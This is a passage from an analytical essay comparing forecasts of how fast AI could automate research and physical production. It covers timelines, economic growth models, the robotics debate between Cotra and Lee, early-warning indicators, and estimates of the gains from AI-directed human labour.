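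The forecasters reached these dates in several ways. Extending recent trends in AI's research judgement gave a superhuman researcher in July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads pointed to late 2027, and staff reports of how much faster they work pointed to mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, came from keeping only the runs of the forecasters' model that matched METR's estimate. Most of these methods rely on METR's report or Anthropic's own figures, so they would tend to be wrong together, which makes the narrow spread of about a year and a half less reassuring. The forecasters also could not settle on a reason their model had missed the acceleration.

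Between April 2025 and November 2026, the team moved its dates several years later and then back again. These revisions all concern work that people do at computers, so they are not evidence about how quickly robots and factories could follow.

### Cotra: production follows research within a few years

Cotra's path begins a little later. She applies her three thresholds of adequacy, parity and supremacy to AI research and then to AI production, which gives six milestones. In her post on Planned Obsolescence, she expects AI research to reach adequacy in the next couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. If each step took the full time, the dates would be roughly 2028, 2030 and 2031. She expects the last step to be the quickest because AI at parity would be equivalent to millions of AI researchers, compared with today's thousands.

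The three production milestones come afterwards. By the time AI production reaches supremacy, people would no longer be able to contribute to any physical goal with a measurable result, such as launching a rocket or mining ore.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, she was more specific about the gap between research and production. In the early 2030s she expects AI that beats the best human experts at every task they can do remotely. People could still do the physical work at first, building robots under the AI's direction or for their own reasons. The AI would then control enough machines to run chip factories, repair them and gather their raw materials "maybe within a year, maybe within a couple years". She stressed that she was very unsure how hard this would be, but robotics seemed to her to be advancing quickly because of larger models and more data, just like other AI.

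AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues more directly for a short gap. Some remote jobs, such as animation and mechanical engineering, already require spatial reasoning and predicting how objects move. AI that could do every remote job would therefore have most of the skills needed to operate a robot. If so, the remaining delay comes from making the robots. The argument is weakest for skills that depend on touch, since no remote job involves feeling whether a screw has caught its thread.

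Cotra's expert-beating AI is the same milestone that Lifland and colleagues now give a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Combining their date with her gap would put self-sufficient AI at around 2029 or 2030, almost exactly when *AI 2027* had it arriving. But this estimate combines the most aggressive part of each forecast, and it assumes the gap would be just as long if this AI arrived several years earlier, when the world would have fewer robots and less experience using them.

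### Davidson: capable within three years, in use within ten

In 2023, Davidson forecast even odds of a capabilities takeoff in under three years and about ten years for deployment, so most of the delay would come after AI has become capable.

Most of Davidson's later work describes faster change. Lifland and colleagues use a simple model of his that produces superintelligence in about a year, if better software can keep progress accelerating without more chips. His 2026 growth model, published with co-authors, reaches unbounded growth within six years. In *The industrial explosion*, he and Rose Hadshar argue that people working under AI direction could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, before robots replace them. If that took five years, output would grow by 58% a year. This measures something different from Davidson's deployment estimate, but it implies much faster physical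 change than most readers would infer from ten years of deployment.

### Narratives of a more gradual change

*A 2032 Takeoff Story*, from November 2025, describes robots and AI services spreading for several years before takeoff. It calls the years from 2028 to 2030 the "1% AI economy". In this period, new designs make AI more reliable, and household robots work but most people don't have access to one, which is about the stage Waymo's driverless taxis had reached in 2025. The "10% AI economy" follows from 2030 to 2032, with unemployment at 7–8%.

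In this scenario, China has about five times as much energy, talent and robots as its rivals but only a fifth of the capital and computing power. It starts 15 years behind in lithography, the technique of printing circuits onto chips, and has to develop its own machines. Even moving twice as fast as the Dutch company ASML did, it has only mastered mass production with an older type of lithography by around 2030. The transition leaves voters and governments time to react, and AI becomes one of the main social issues for many people before the takeoff begins.

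Rudolf's *A history of the future 2025 2040* describes a gradual transition over fifteen years. Its readers argued about who would be in charge by the end. One asked whether private AI companies would have replaced the US government if they owned most of the robots. The reply was that politicians are good at recognising threats to their power, and that a single government would face several competing companies. A government that feels threatened could delay the transition by stopping a robot build-out that was technically possible.

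The AI Futures Project has also written a scenario in which governments deliberately slow AI development. In *AI 2040* (2026), by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, the US and China reach a deal in 2029, just before AI research would have become fully automated, and postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies then have to make their AI research public, and dozens of them catch up with the leaders while capabilities rise slowly. The scenario's website describes the deal as a recommendation, not a forecast, though the project does intend the deal's consequences as predictions.

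Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes unprecedented economic growth during a pause of a couple of years in frontier AI development. Its reporter argues that even the AI of mid-2026 could drive years of growth if companies had enough data centres to run it. On this path, factories and institutions have time to catch up with AI, so the gap between automated research and a changed economy might be much smaller, even though the whole transition takes longer.

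### Economic models with adjustable assumptions

Economists and forecasters have also built models in which a user can change the assumptions and see how the path changes. The research group Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) links the development of AI to the rest of the economy in a loop:

1. The economy invests in chips, data centres and research. Together these increase *effective compute*, which counts both the amount of computation available and how efficiently software uses it.
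2. More effective compute lets AI take over more kinds of task. It also increases the number of digital workers available for each task that AI can already do.
3. Those digital workers, the remaining human workers and ordinary equipment produce output. Part of the output goes back into step 1.

In the model, tasks that AI cannot do slow the loop by acting as bottlenecks, and so does the extra cost of expanding equipment quickly. A country that tries to build ten years' worth of factories in one year pays far more for each of them. Users can also add a resource, such as land, that investment cannot increase. The model includes two extreme cases for workers whose tasks AI takes over. Either they all move smoothly to other tasks, or none of them ever works again.

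GATE's simplifications could make its growth estimates too high or too low. In the model, a single planner chooses all investment to maximize people's consumption over time, and in the basic version the planner knows the future perfectly. Real investors are uncertain and don't receive all the benefits of the research they pay for, so they would probably invest later and less. Optional settings can represent both problems. But GATE also leaves out productivity gains unrelated to AI, and this omission would make its growth estimates too low.

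GATE's most important limitation for physical work is that it doesn't distinguish between manual and cognitive tasks in how hard they are to automate, so more computation eventually automates any task. It can therefore model how the cost of equipment slows growth, but not a world in which AI has mastered all of science and still can't do manual work such as fitting pipes.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, look only at cognitive work, and only as far as 2030. They compare three paths for AI:

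- With modest change, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030, and unemployment rises by a tenth of a point.
- With substantial change, GDP is about 8% higher by 2030, and employment in cognitive work is about 4% lower. The median answers in a survey of US adults fitted this path.
- With extreme change, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP grows by 15% a year, workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one cognitive worker in five is unemployed.

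An economy growing 15% a year doubles in about five years, so even the extreme path falls just short of the four-year doubling that defines a slow takeoff. But 15% is remarkably fast for an economy in which people still do more than half of the cognitive work and nearly all of the physical work. Jones and Tonetti found earlier that making AI infinitely good at half of all human work would produce a one-time output gain of only 18%. The new model also includes innovation and lets displaced workers look for other jobs, which may explain much of the difference. The three paths are illustrations, with no probabilities assigned.

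Earlier forecasts had a much narrower range. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists a March 2023 estimate from Goldman Sachs that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, and a May 2023 estimate of 2.8 points from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. But in an expert survey from spring 2026, technologists, economists and professional forecasters thought the fastest AI progress could push US growth to rates last seen around the Second World War (Chivers, 2026, *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*). The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* also considers a wide range of outcomes. In the mildest of its five scenarios, "Slow Burn", AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks and few organisations adopt it.

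Surveys are less informative about physical automation. The closest question, in the survey of AI researchers, was about the full automation of labour, and the median answer was 2116. Answers to short questions about dates are also hard to interpret, because people can have very different machines in mind. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a conference panel of ten people, seven of whom expected AI that could do everything humans can by 2030. Eight of the ten also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. When she pressed them, some said they had meant something much milder by general AI.

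### Forecasts of decades

Some forecasters doubt that AI will quickly automate even computer-based work. An essay published by Epoch AI gives a median estimate of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work. Its author calls this aggressive by most people's standards, since the economist William Nordhaus thinks AI that surpasses people may be more than a century away.

Recent progress makes such long estimates look less plausible for pure mathematics. In Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman discussed whether AI would solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, within five years. In late November 2026, the blogger thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had already proved it. However, mathematics needs no laboratory, so its pace is weak evidence of how fast laboratory research will advance.

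Timothy B. Lee's scepticism is mainly about the physical world. In his exchange with Cotra, he gives a median estimate of 50 years until self-sufficient AI, with less than a 10% chance that it arrives in the next 20 years and a 10–20% chance that it never does. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not to arrive within ten years. In Cotra (2026), *Self-sufficient AI*, she had called five to ten years plausible.

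Lee bases his view on years of reporting about robots. Six years before the conversation, he visited a university where robots made by the company Starship delivered lunch. They were wheeled boxes that travelled at four miles an hour, and they worked so well that he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still far from ubiquitous, even though they needed no major hardware breakthrough. Lee suspects that making them reliable and easy to repair took a lot of engineering, and that thin profits slowed expansion. He expects humanoid robots to be much harder. Even after someone builds a prototype with all the abilities of a human body, he thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to produce between 100 million and a billion cheap, durable copies.

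His range of 10 to 20 years is consistent with very fast growth. If manufacturers made 10,000 humanoid robots this year, a figure Cotra uses, and doubled production every year, and no robot wore out, there would be about 5 million robots after nine years. The total would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth.

So Cotra and Lee could agree on the rate of growth and still disagree on the date. Cotra thinks that a self-sufficient AI population of reasonable size would need millions of robot bodies, which annual doubling would supply within a decade. She also suspects that software limits today's robots more than hardware does, in which case the doubling may already have begun. Lee thinks that it has not begun, because current hands and joints are not good enough. He adds that robots whose elbows fail after a week are useless, however many a factory can make.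 Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, also start from the fact that companies can copy software freely but have to manufacture every robot.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about tacit knowledge. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much depends on what particular workers know about particular machines. Cotra expects AI to have learned much of this on the job by then, since automating that work would be very profitable. She also thinks AI might learn new physical tasks quickly by trial and error.

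Cotra sees a second route to self-sufficiency that could bypass robots. AI far more intelligent than people might direct laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that smart enough AI would probably find some way to sustain itself, but thinks a new kind of technology could take decades to develop. Nobody can tell how much faster a superintelligence would invent it. Their forecasts therefore differ partly because of this route, and counting robots cannot explain that part of the gap.

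Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the change to take decades for a different reason. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and the slow process in which people and organisations change how they work. Progress in the first stage does not automatically speed up the last. Where mistakes can kill people or cost a lot of money, developers have to expand in small steps and learn from each one, as makers of self-driving cars have done. On this view, even automated AI research would mainly produce better methods, which would still have to go through the same cautious trials and reorganisation as earlier technologies.

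Their argument fits the history of electric motors well, but it is less persuasive for new firms that organise around AI from the start.

### Why the forecasts are so far apart

The table compares the main paths. The fourth column gives the forecast rate of economic growth or, for paths without one, the closest measure of pace.

| Path | Start | Length | Peak growth or nearest measure | Main brake |
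|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, original version | AI takes over coding in 2027 | About 3 years to self-sufficient AI | Factories spread across prairies in 2030 | Building robots and factories |
| Cotra | Expert-beating AI in the early 2030s | 1 year to a few years until machines can make more AI | A good chance of 10,000 years' worth of progress by 2050 | Making enough machines for AI to control |
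| Davidson, 2023 | AI can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks | Even odds of under 3 years to 100%; about 10 years to deploy | Successive doublings of output get shorter | Deployment |
| *A 2032 Takeoff Story* | "1% AI economy" from 2028 | About 4 years before takeoff | 7–8% unemployment by 2032 | Reliability and chip-making |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme path | 2026 | Runs to 2030 | 15% a year | Cognitive tasks that AI can't yet do |
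| *AI 2040* | US–China deal in 2029 | 11 years to superintelligence | Growth without precedent | Deliberate restraint |
| Lee | Humanoid robots as capable as people, which do not yet exist | Median of 50 years from now to self-sufficient AI | Under 10% chance of self-sufficiency in 20 years | Robot hardware, repairs and tacit knowledge |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Already under way | Decades | Similar to earlier major technologies | People and organisations changing how they work |

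The timelines differ partly because they end at different points. Lee's 50-year figure runs until AI needs no people at all, even to climb a telephone pole or crawl under a floor to connect a cable. He thinks an AI that relied on people for such jobs could run a society a decade or more earlier. An economy could double several times before AI became fully independent of people.

The largest factual disagreement is about how much intelligence can help with physical production. In *AI 2027*, and to a lesser extent in Cotra's account, superhuman AI designs better robots, trains them quickly and organises their manufacture, so it overcomes most physical obstacles soon after the intellectual ones. Lee, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that overcoming the physical obstacles will mainly take time spent building, testing and repairing things in the real world. Nobody has observed AI that is better than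 every human engineer, so both sides have to extrapolate. More historical evidence supports the slower view, but all of it comes from machines that could not help design their successors.

The length of the transition could depend as much on politics as on engineering. Cotra says that people who worry about catastrophe often expect AI to overturn society within a week to five years, and want to stretch that to ten. Enthusiasts often expect the benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread, and want to cut that to 35. The timelines the two groups want are much closer together than the ones they expect.

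The date when AI research becomes automated explains much less of the spread. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for superhuman coding and research moved by a few years during 2026, while Cotra and Lee are about 40 years apart on self-sufficient AI. The November forecasts would narrow that gap only if the AI that arrived in 2027 or 2028 were much better than people at getting robots built.

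## Would robots spread before science is fully automated, or after?

Forecasters disagree about whether robots would spread before or after science is fully automated, and the order affects which early signs to watch for. If AI takes over research while robots are still rare, most workplaces will look ordinary until late in the process. But if AI has to spread through ordinary jobs before it can do research alone, most people will notice the change years before science is fully automated.

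### The case for research first

*The industrial explosion* argues that physical change would start later than change in AI research and run more slowly. It would start later because cognitive tasks are easier to automate. AI research covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work, and companies already have records of how people do it, such as documents and meeting notes. Data on physical tasks is expensive to collect.

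It would run more slowly partly because robots improve more slowly than AI. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. They think robots double in efficiency every one to four years. At those rates, after four years a fixed budget would buy at least 64 times as much AI, while robots would be only 2 to 16 times as efficient. Manufacturing adds further delay, since building millions of humanoid robots would take years even with a perfect design.

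Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark now believes that AI research will be automated end to end (*Automating AI Research*, 2026). Hardly any of that work is physical, apart from building and maintaining data centres, so AI could take it over while robots are still rare.

Very capable AI may not solve robotics as quickly as many scenarios assume. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* predicts that AI will reduce the number of rounds of building and testing without eliminating them. Automated researchers can check a new language model entirely inside a computer, but they have to try out a new robot in the real world. Present hardware would also limit what better software could do. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while one robot hand sold by Unitree has 94 sensors. The British research agency ARIA is funding new kinds of touch-sensitive skin and artificial muscle. AI could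 suggest materials and layouts for them, but a simulation is a poor substitute for seeing whether a sensor survives a month of heavy use.

One reader replied that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in hours, so AI that learned better than people should be able to as well. If so, existing robots would become much more useful almost as soon as such AI arrived, though there would still be few robots.

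A shortage of data could even cause robots to spread before science is fully automated. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* reports an Epoch AI finding that the largest models for handling objects train on only about 1% of the computation that leading models in other fields use. A lack of data appears to be holding them back. Simulation might provide that data, but if robots have to gather it at work, large numbers of mediocre robots would have to spread before good ones could exist. That spread would be visible whatever was happening in AI research.

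### The case for broad automation first

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* reaches the opposite conclusion from two premises.

One argument for robots spreading before science is fully automated is that research contributes less to growth than people assume. US output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Official estimates credit private research with about 0.2 percentage points of that, and Epoch AI thinks public research added about as much. Together they explain only about a fifth of the growth, while more equipment explains about half. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. AI companies would therefore earn far more by automating ordinary work than by automating research.

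The other premise is that a researcher's job requires much more than reasoning. Epoch AI examined 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists, and judged that reasoning, writing and coding alone would be enough for only six of them, and for only one of the five most important. The most important task is following safety procedures when handling toxic materials. Other tasks include preparing tissue samples, operating electron microscopes and directing a long study. AI that could do the whole job could also do most other jobs, so companies would have used it to automate a large share of them, in several disruptive waves, before AI took over research.

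The premise about growth shows where most of the value lies, not which jobs AI will take over first. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argues that every serious AI company is trying above all to automate its own research, and works on automating other jobs mainly to raise or earn money. AI researchers would then see their work automated steadily, while teachers would see little automation for a while and then a great deal at once. The essay predicts a year or two in which publicly available models perform well below their potential at tasks unrelated to AI research, because the most talented staff are working on that research instead.

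Epoch AI points out that most of the benefit of research goes to people other than those who pay for it, which weakens the incentive to automate it. This is less true of an AI company that improves its own models, since it keeps the advantage at least until its rivals catch up. But the company also needs revenue, and a chip that is running experiments cannot serve customers at the same time. How companies divide their chips between experiments and customers would be good evidence of which side is right.

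The premise about research jobs is convincing for medicine but much less so for AI research, which doesn't involve handling tissue. Even in medicine, some of the eight harder tasks aren't physical. Planning a study, for example, mainly requires persistence and judgement, and AI agents have become considerably better at long projects since the article appeared in 2025. Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its AI research also suggests that AI companies are automating their own work early. But the estimate doesn't refute Epoch AI's claim, which is about the last tasks in a research job to be automated.

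Epoch AI also doubts that automated AI research could accelerate for long on its own, because experiments need chips as well as ideas. If ideas and experiments can replace each other only as easily as labour and equipment can in US manufacturing (an elasticity of substitution of 0.7), the acceleration would fade before it made AI software ten times as efficient. Going further would require more chips, and therefore AI working throughout the chip supply chain. Epoch AI admits that the evidence is poor, since nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity in AI research itself.

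### Automated science requires at least some robots

Fully automated science by definition includes automated experiments, so machines must be running laboratories before it arrives. Some physical signs must therefore come first, however quickly AI takes over the work that can be done on a computer.

Robots could still be uncommon when science is fully automated. The world has roughly 10 million researchers and about 3.5 billion workers, so if one laboratory robot replaced each researcher, the robots would equal about 0.3% of the workforce. Many of them could be specialised machines that move liquids between tubes and can't do other physical work, such as unloading a lorry. Shops and building sites might therefore look much the same as before, even though laboratories and their suppliers would look very different.

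Other sciences need machines that can work almost anywhere. Geologists climb cliffs, ecologists wade through marshes, and doctors running clinical trials examine patients. Machines that could do all of this would be nearly as versatile as people, and employers would probably use them outside research too. Epoch AI's argument therefore becomes stronger as fewer fields remain to be automated. Although chemistry could run without people long before robots were common elsewhere, science as a whole probably could not.

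How soon laboratory science would be automated after AI research depends on how well AI can apply what it has learned to other fields. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Some participants thought it obvious that AI good enough to do AI research would succeed at many other things. Others thought it would need large amounts of new data in each field, or slow trial and error in which every experiment depends on the result of the last. If the second group is right, there would be a lag between automated AI research and large effects on the world, which governments could use to prepare. The paper suggests tracking how much data AI needs to learn a new task, and whether that amount falls as AI does more of the research.

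### What makes a good early sign?

A sign can settle a dispute only if the two sides expect different things, and workshop participants found few such signs. When AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress saw a limit to the models' intelligence. People who expected fast progress blamed the software connecting the models to the computer, and predicted that performance would soon catch up. Successes, such as the rapid automation of some research tasks, are just as ambiguous. They could mean that the rest will follow, or that those tasks were unusually easy to define and check.

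Tests can also be misleading, because an AI system can pass a bar exam largely by memorising a huge amount of training material, without the other skills a lawyer needs. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* recommends defining milestones by real tasks with economic consequences, which are harder to pass by an unexpected shortcut. Such milestones may come later than a test would, because a company has to put the system to work first. The public may also be reluctant to act as test subjects, as Cotra notes in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan.

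### Would GDP give a warning?

World output, which Christiano uses to define a slow takeoff, may be a late sign of one. Output may respond only after companies have deployed AI widely, when the most important events could already be over. Power can shift well before output does. By 1700 European states ruled much of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output did not clearly accelerate until the nineteenth century.

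*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes a more mathematical objection. It divides the economy into what AI produces and what everything else produces. Even if the AI part grows very quickly, it hardly affects the total until it is nearly as large as the rest, so AI could develop gradually for many years and still appear in GDP as a sudden jump.

Christiano replied with a calculation that assumes AI output simply adds to human output and triples every year. World output first doubles in a single year when AI output goes from about 100% to 300% of human output. But world output has already doubled over the previous four years, as AI output grew from almost nothing to match human output, so the takeoff is slow by his test. If AI output grows much faster than threefold a year, the takeoff is fast. The table applies his reasoning to two cases in which human output grows by 3% a year.

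| Year | World growth if AI output triples yearly | World growth if AI output grows fivefold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Four years before the one-year doubling | 6% | 3% |
| Three years before | 10% | 4% |
| Two years before | 23% | 8% |
| One year before | 52% | 28% |
| The one-year doubling | 100% | 100% |

GDP gives two or three years' warning of the doubling in the first case, and one or two in the second. It gives much less warning of what AI can do. Growth reaches 10% in the first case only as AI output approaches a tenth of human output. AI researchers are a tiny fraction of the workforce, so AI could replace all of them while its output was still far below that level.

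Christiano expects output to rise more gradually than in this calculation, because AI and people are more productive together than apart, computers take time to build, and investment cannot keep growing at its recent pace. But he also thinks most AI systems might work on AI research, in which case progress could accelerate when AI was doing the work of millions of people instead of billions. Weighing these up, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at 40–50%, up from 30% when he proposed the test, and thought most of the fast cases would be close to the boundary. GDP is therefore a reasonable measure of how far the economy has changed, but a poor early sign of automated research.

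### Signs of automated AI research

Toner and colleagues list signs that should appear sooner, in three groups:

- *Broad abilities*, such as completing tasks that take people months, coping with "messy" tasks that have no clear measure of success, and learning new facts and skills on the job.
- *Benchmarks for AI research*, arranged as a ladder. The rungs are engineering, running experiments, proposing ideas, and setting the direction of research.
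- *Changes inside AI companies*, including how they spend their research budgets, whom they hire, how large a task they delegate to AI, and how far their internal models are ahead of the public ones.

Abilities and benchmarks can give early warning because a system has to be able to do a task before anyone relies on it. Changes inside companies reflect real use, but they may come late and are often secret. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top rungs of the ladder, proposing ideas and setting direction, and they warn that there may be little evidence of progress on them until shortly before full automation. The time AI takes to climb the lower rungs might be a rough guide to the rest.

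They think measurements of the pace of AI progress are especially valuable and relatively easy to collect. METR's assessment of Anthropic was one such measurement, and Anthropic's redactions confirmed their concern about access.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 more specific measures and stress that none is enough alone. Several could help to decide between Epoch AI and its critics. One is how a company divides its computing power between research and customers. Another is the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of staff, which should rise as machines take over the work. Chan and colleagues think outsiders could start by estimating headcounts and computing use from public sources.

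Steve Newman, who helped to write the CSET report, had already drawn up a list of signs that the general public could see. In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, he compares a slow scenario, in which AI has changed life by 2035 about as much as smartphones did, with a fast one. Even in the fast one, he struggled to imagine AI that could replace people in more than 95% of economic activity before the end of 2028. His signs of the fast path include:

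- agents that pursue goals independently for hours, and that people outside the circle of early adopters use
- people finding it worthwhile to give AI longer and longer tasks
- reasoning models that also improve at tasks without clear right answers
- rapidly rising spending on data centres
- about one breakthrough a year as important as the first reasoning models

On the fast path, Newman expected major progress on many of these in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. OpenAI's "research intern" partly meets the condition about longer tasks, though OpenAI's agents still often need human help. Newman also warned against treating slow adoption as proof of slow progress. Regulation and inertia could keep AI out of most workplaces without slowing its development. This could last until the systems became so capable that firms had strong reasons to get around the obstacles.

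Neither Newman's list nor CSET's includes robots, and spending on data centres is the only clearly physical sign in either. The omission is reasonable for CSET, which was studying AI research, but it is a gap in Newman's list, because 95% of economic activity includes a lot of physical work.

### Humanoid robots or any machine that replaces people?

Lee calls humanoid robots the "canary in the coal mine". He expects other robots to improve too, but thinks they will usually work alongside people. A robot bolted to a factory floor can do most of a job more cheaply than a humanoid, as long as a person brings it parts and repairs it. Companies would then automate 95% to 99% of the work, hire people for the rest, and expand the whole system. If robotics progressed rapidly with very few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. If humanoids could replace a growing share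 of workers directly, he could imagine them replacing all workers after a decade or so.

He cares less about a robot's appearance than about its cost, reliability and ease of repair. Cheap, durable humanoids with clumsy hands would still be very useful, because engineers could redesign machines with larger knobs. If the number of even mediocre humanoids rose rapidly, he would conclude that he had been too sceptical.

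Cotra replies that any automation of the AI supply chain counts, whatever the machines look like. She would like someone to map the chain from mines to data centres, record what people and machines do at each step, and track how many people today's AI systems need to keep running, which she guesses is tens of millions. Her forecasts imply that machines should take over more of the steps within a few years. If they don't, she will conclude that progress is slower than she thought. She would also like graphs of how quickly robotic hands are improving and how many humanoid robots companies make.

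Which sign is better depends on what one wants to predict. If machines do 99% of the work, the same number of people can support a hundred times as much production. An economy could therefore be transformed with hardly any humanoids in it, and counting only humanoids would miss the change. Lee's sign is more informative for predicting when AI will need no people at all, because that requires automating the last 1% of the work. Lee points out that this work is scattered around the world. A mine in Chile that needs a person for one awkward job needs that person on site.

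Cotra's measure covers both outcomes but would be hard to interpret during a boom. If chip makers doubled their output and halved the labour needed for each chip, they would employ as many people as before. The number of workers per unit of computing power would show the change more clearly.

Davidson and Hadshar think that many early robots may be humanoid because most equipment is designed for people, and that more efficient specialised machines would come later. A falling share of humanoids could then mean either that robotics had stalled or that specialised machines were replacing them.

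### What each view predicts

The table compares the signs before AI research is fully automated, between that point and the full automation of science, and after science is fully automated. Lee and Cotra did not tie their signs to these milestones, so their rows show the order in which the signs should appear if machines eventually take over all the work.

| View | Before AI research is fully automated | Between automated AI research and fully automated science | After science is fully automated |
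|---|---|---|---|
| Research first (*The industrial explosion*) | Faster AI progress; few new robots | People doing physical work under AI direction, then more capable robots | Robot factories that build more robot factories |
| Broad automation first (Epoch AI) | AI doing many ordinary jobs, and public alarm about it | Machines doing most physical work, including experiments | Much faster growth, mostly from work other than research |
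| AI companies automate themselves first (*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*) | Steady automation of AI research; slower change elsewhere | Abrupt change in other office work | No specific prediction |
| Lee | Specialised robots with people beside them | Cheap, durable humanoids replacing more and more workers | Humanoids doing the last 1% |
| Cotra | Machines taking over more steps in chip, power and robot production | AI systems needing thousands of people instead of millions | AI systems needing nobody |

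Almost any of these signs could be a false alarm. Governments might subsidise humanoids that end up in showrooms and research laboratories. Investors might pay for data centres that turn out to have too few customers, and employers might blame AI for job cuts they were planning anyway. Staff at AI companies may sincerely overestimate how much AI helps them. Toner and colleagues cite one experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down. A physical sign is more convincing if buyers keep paying for the machines without subsidies and each unit of output takes fewer people.

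A missed alarm is more dangerous than a false one. Toner and colleagues describe a case in which AI research accelerates enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside the company. Employment figures might not reveal this, because a company could stop relying on its researchers before it stopped employing them. Robot counts wouldn't reveal it either if research were automated before robots spread. Outsiders would have to rely on measurements of AI progress, the gap between internal and public models, or employees willing to speak out. In factories, observers would most likely miss a gradual change, in which ordinary-looking specialised machines take over one step after another while observers wait for humanoid robots.

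## What could people do under AI direction before capable robots exist?

If AI learned to do most office and research work before robots could do physical work, employers could use AI to instruct people step by step in physical tasks. This is called *AI-directed human labour*. A worker might wear a camera and an earpiece, while software recognised the part in the worker's hand, explained where to fit it and pointed out mistakes. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar treat this as the first stage of rapid physical growth, before robot factories. This stage could begin soon after AI became capable enough, because a phone already has the necessary camera and microphone.

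AI could also improve how whole organisations work. It could compare recordings from thousands of workers to find better methods for a factory, or rearrange a construction project when one crew fell behind. Davidson and Hadshar expect the pace to depend on regulation and on how readily people adapt.

### The tenfold estimate

They estimate that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three gains:

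| Change | Gain in output | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | About 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average firm |
| More manual workers | About 2 times | A guess that many people would move from office work to physical work |

The product is 12, which they round down. They call the paper a rough research note and say they are uncertain about the size of each gain.

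The first figure comes from studies of how much output varies between people in mostly manual jobs. In one, the standard deviation was about 20% of average output, so a worker three standard deviations above the average, roughly one in 700, would produce 1.6 times the average. A similar study implies 1.9 times. AI direction would have to bring ordinary workers up to this level, although part of the best workers' advantage is strength and dexterity, which instructions cannot supply. Davidson and Hadshar think AI might also find better methods than those of today's best workers.

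Measured productivity gains from AI have so far been smaller than a doubling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a review in which AI usually raised productivity by 20–60% in controlled studies and by 15–30% in most workplace experiments.

To estimate the gain from better organisations, Davidson and Hadshar use firms two standard deviations above the average, which are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. They don't use three because AI could quickly improve a firm's planning but not the quality of its equipment. The figure for extra workers has the least evidence. Moving all office workers into physical jobs would double the manual workforce in a country where half of workers already do such jobs. The gain would be smaller in poorer countries, where most people already farm, build or make things.

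### Comparison with wartime factories and well-run firms

The American mobilisation for the Second World War shows what a country can do by moving people into factories. US factories more than doubled their output between 1939 and 1943, according to official statistics. The number of factory workers rose from about 10 million to more than 17 million, and their average week lengthened from 38 hours to 45. Together, these changes doubled the hours worked, so output per hour rose only modestly.

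The war therefore supports the estimate for extra workers much better than it supports the other two. But it was an unusually favourable case, because the country started with millions of unemployed people. Some products also became much more efficient to make. Shipyards cut the labour needed for a Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, by more than half in about two years, though they also invested heavily in new equipment.

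Differences between firms are real, but turning an average firm into an excellent one is hard. Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues tested this in *Does Management Matter?* (2013) by sending consultants into Indian textile mills to introduce standard practices for quality, maintenance and stock control. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. AI advice could be cheaper and more thorough than a consultant's, and it would not end after a few months, but a 17% gain is still far short of a threefold one.

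Early industrial AI did not produce quick gains either. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used US Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021 and found that manufacturers that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable in the short run, with gains only later. Stocks of half-finished goods grew while the firms adjusted their production. This AI was much less capable than today's and could not talk a worker through a job, but changing a production line would still be disruptive with better AI.

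Multiplying the three gains may also overstate the total, for two reasons. The best firms are productive partly because they employ the best workers, so the first two figures may count some of the same advantage twice. Extra workers also need tools and space. Suppose that labour accounts for two-thirds of output and equipment for the rest, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If the equipment stayed the same, doubling the number of workers and making each twice as productive would only double output. If better organisation then tripled output, the total would be 6 times the original instead of 12. If it added 17%, the total would be about 2.3 times.

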